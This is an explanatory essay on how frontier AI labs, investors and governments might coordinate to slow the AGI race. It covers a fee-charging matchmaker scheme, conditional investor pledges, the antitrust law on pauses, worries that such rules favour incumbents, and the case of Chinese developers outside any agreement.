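A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, lets anyone run the model but can still keep its latest research secret. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter supporting open-weight models, and Google and OpenAI joined later, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic did not sign. It warned that criminals could use such models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, Willison reports. The same objection applies to publishing dangerous research.

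### A matchmaker that charges a fee

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes an organisation that would help labs share data, computing power and some technical discoveries. It would charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on alignment research. A Pigouvian charge is one that equals the harm an activity does to other people.

Suppose two labs could each gain 5 by sharing data, but arranging the deal themselves would cost them 12 in total. That is more than their combined gain of 10, so they don't make the deal. If a matchmaker could arrange it for a fee of 3, split equally, each lab would gain 3.5.

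The labs might then make their next deal privately and save 1.5 each. Kapelko answers that the matchmaker would exclude them if it found out. If they made one deal a year and valued next year's profit at 90 percent of this year's, exclusion would cost each lab 31.5. With only a few frontier labs, the others would probably notice a secret partnership.

Sharing also helps the labs reach dangerous capabilities sooner, so the fee has to cover the extra expected damage. In Kapelko's formula, the fee rises in proportion to the size of a catastrophe. If the deal is worth 10 to the labs and a loss of 100 requires a fee of 3, they would accept. A loss of 400 would require a fee of 12, and they would refuse. Kapelko assumes that large labs gain far more from working together than any reasonable fee. That assumption fails if the potential catastrophe is bad enough, because the labs won't voluntarily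 pay a fee that covers the expected damage.

The money could also do harm, because some alignment research makes models more capable. Kapelko finds that once too much of the fund's work does so, arranging more deals can't make up for it. The matchmaker would therefore have to measure this effect and reject projects where it was too large. The scheme would try to make AI safe enough that labs no longer rush into a deployment they expect to regret, the situation Tan calls the "suicide region", but even at its best the scheme wouldn't slow anyone down.

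### Investors who act together

A single investor in Anthropic's May funding round could not have asked for much, because others wanted the same shares. A group could ask for more. Suppose a developer is raising $50 billion and other investors are ready to put in an extra $20 billion. The developer can replace all of the money if one investor withholds $1.6 billion, but it will be $10 billion short if a group withholds $30 billion.

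Investors could also use a conditional pledge. Each could promise to insist on an independent safety audit only if investors with at least $30 billion between them made the same promise. If the pledge fell short of that total, nobody would lose a place in the round for having signed it. Once the group was large enough, the developer could offer one or two members a better price to leave the group. The group would need enough members to stay above the threshold if a few left, or a contract that penalized leaving.

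Investors could also make a pause easier to afford. In the earlier example of a smaller developer, a six-month stall raised the first year's shortfall from about $6 billion to $13 billion. Investors could promise the extra $7 billion in advance and pay it once an auditor confirmed that frontier training had stopped. The developer would still lose customers to its rivals, but it wouldn't have to sell shares at a bad moment.

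No group of investors is known to have made either promise to a frontier developer. Withdrawing money can work when the lenders involved supply most of an industry's credit, as the coal lenders showed. But investors who coordinate take a legal risk. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shares in coal companies to reduce coal production. A federal judge let most of the case proceed in 2025. Investors who jointly pressed AI companies to develop less could face a similar lawsuit.

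### What competing labs may agree on

American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as automatically illegal. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, but it is also the form of collaboration most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

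A pause is risky because rivals would be agreeing to keep better products from their customers. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, lists "the suppression of innovation" among the harms that should matter when competitors work together. It was responding to an inquiry that the US competition agencies opened in February 2026.

A safety motive may not be a sufficient legal defence either. An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. AI companies could argue that an AI catastrophe would be far worse than a badly built bridge, but they would still be asking a court to accept that competition is too dangerous.

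Labs face less antitrust risk when they share safety research or write common standards. Gan notes that Justice Department guidance applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting. But he also cites lawyers who think the regular meetings planned under the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns.

Labs could reduce the uncertainty by describing a proposed agreement to the Justice Department and asking for its view in a business review letter, as ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, suggests for joint work on AI security. Another Lawfare article proposes that Congress protect responsible cooperation by law, and that the agencies confirm they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

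A lab may also slow down on its own because it sees a rival doing so. The Supreme Court said in 1993 that companies don't break antitrust law merely by following each other's behaviour without an agreement. The restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models, where each firm responds to what the other does, might therefore need no exemption.

A public pledge to slow down if rivals do is harder to classify. In 2010, the Federal Trade Commission accused the truck rental company U-Haul of inviting a rival to collude on prices, partly through remarks on a call with investors. A lab could lower the risk of a similar accusation by addressing its offer to the government. US law generally protects companies that jointly ask for legislation, even if the law they want would reduce competition. Once Congress has limited how fast labs can develop AI, a lab that obeys the limit isn't making an agreement with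 its rivals.

### Whether pacing protects the companies in front

That legal protection worries critics who think the leading labs want rules that keep out new competitors. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to drug companies designing an approval process too expensive for generic drugmakers. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says only labs with large legal teams could cope with such rules, according to Freedom Bunker.

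Fixed costs favour large companies. If audits cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1 percent of its annualized revenue on them, while a developer with $200 million of revenue would spend a quarter. Lawmakers could remove much of this disadvantage by exempting smaller developers until their models reached a certain level of capability.

According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that the effect depends on what a regulation contains, and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies down. A limit on the pace of development would give smaller companies time to catch up if it applied only at the frontier, but would keep the leader ahead if it applied to every serious competitor.

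He has admitted that some rules would help his company. According to Quartz, he said a ban on open-weight models "would protect U.S. AI companies from competition" but had never been his goal. His motives are hard to check, and they matter less than what the rules would do. In Gan's model, a near halt more than triples each lab's expected payoff, entirely because a catastrophe becomes less likely. The model has no prices, so it can't be used to estimate how much the labs would also gain from weaker competition.

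Le Pogam also objects that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but said nothing about controlling the officials who could stop it. A fixed waiting period leaves officials less room for favouritism than a general power to block models, though Amodei wants both, along with the power to extend the wait. Amodei's argument, quoted by thezvi, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" is a fair reason to want a regulator, but it doesn't explain how to keep the regulator honest.

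### Developers outside the agreement

A US law or a pledge between American companies would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei thinks leading US labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If US developers slowed to half speed while Chinese developers kept their current pace, a 6-month lead would last one year and a 12-month lead would last two.

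The lead might last longer if Chinese developers depend partly on American progress. One way to catch up is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Amodei wants the government to crack down on distillation and keep restricting exports of advanced chips. thezvi agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to be careful, and thinks its lead is larger than Amodei suggests.

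An agreement can reduce the danger even if it doesn't include everyone. In Gan's model, two of three equal labs can roughly halve the chance of catastrophe by nearly halting while the third keeps racing. But the third lab would almost certainly win the prize, so the other two would be reluctant to slow down that much.

A treaty looks distant. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. The US and Chinese governments did take steps in September towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help them respond to an accident, but neither side would learn from it how fast the other was developing AI.

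American developers could limit the risk of slowing down by making their pledge depend on their lead. If they are nine months ahead, for example, they could promise to work at half speed as long as they stay at least three months ahead of every developer outside the pledge. If the outsiders keep their present pace, the pledge lasts a year. If one speeds up, the pledge ends sooner, while the Americans are still ahead. The American developers would first have to agree on how to measure the lead, and a company that wanted to return to full speed would have a reason to say the lead was shrinking.
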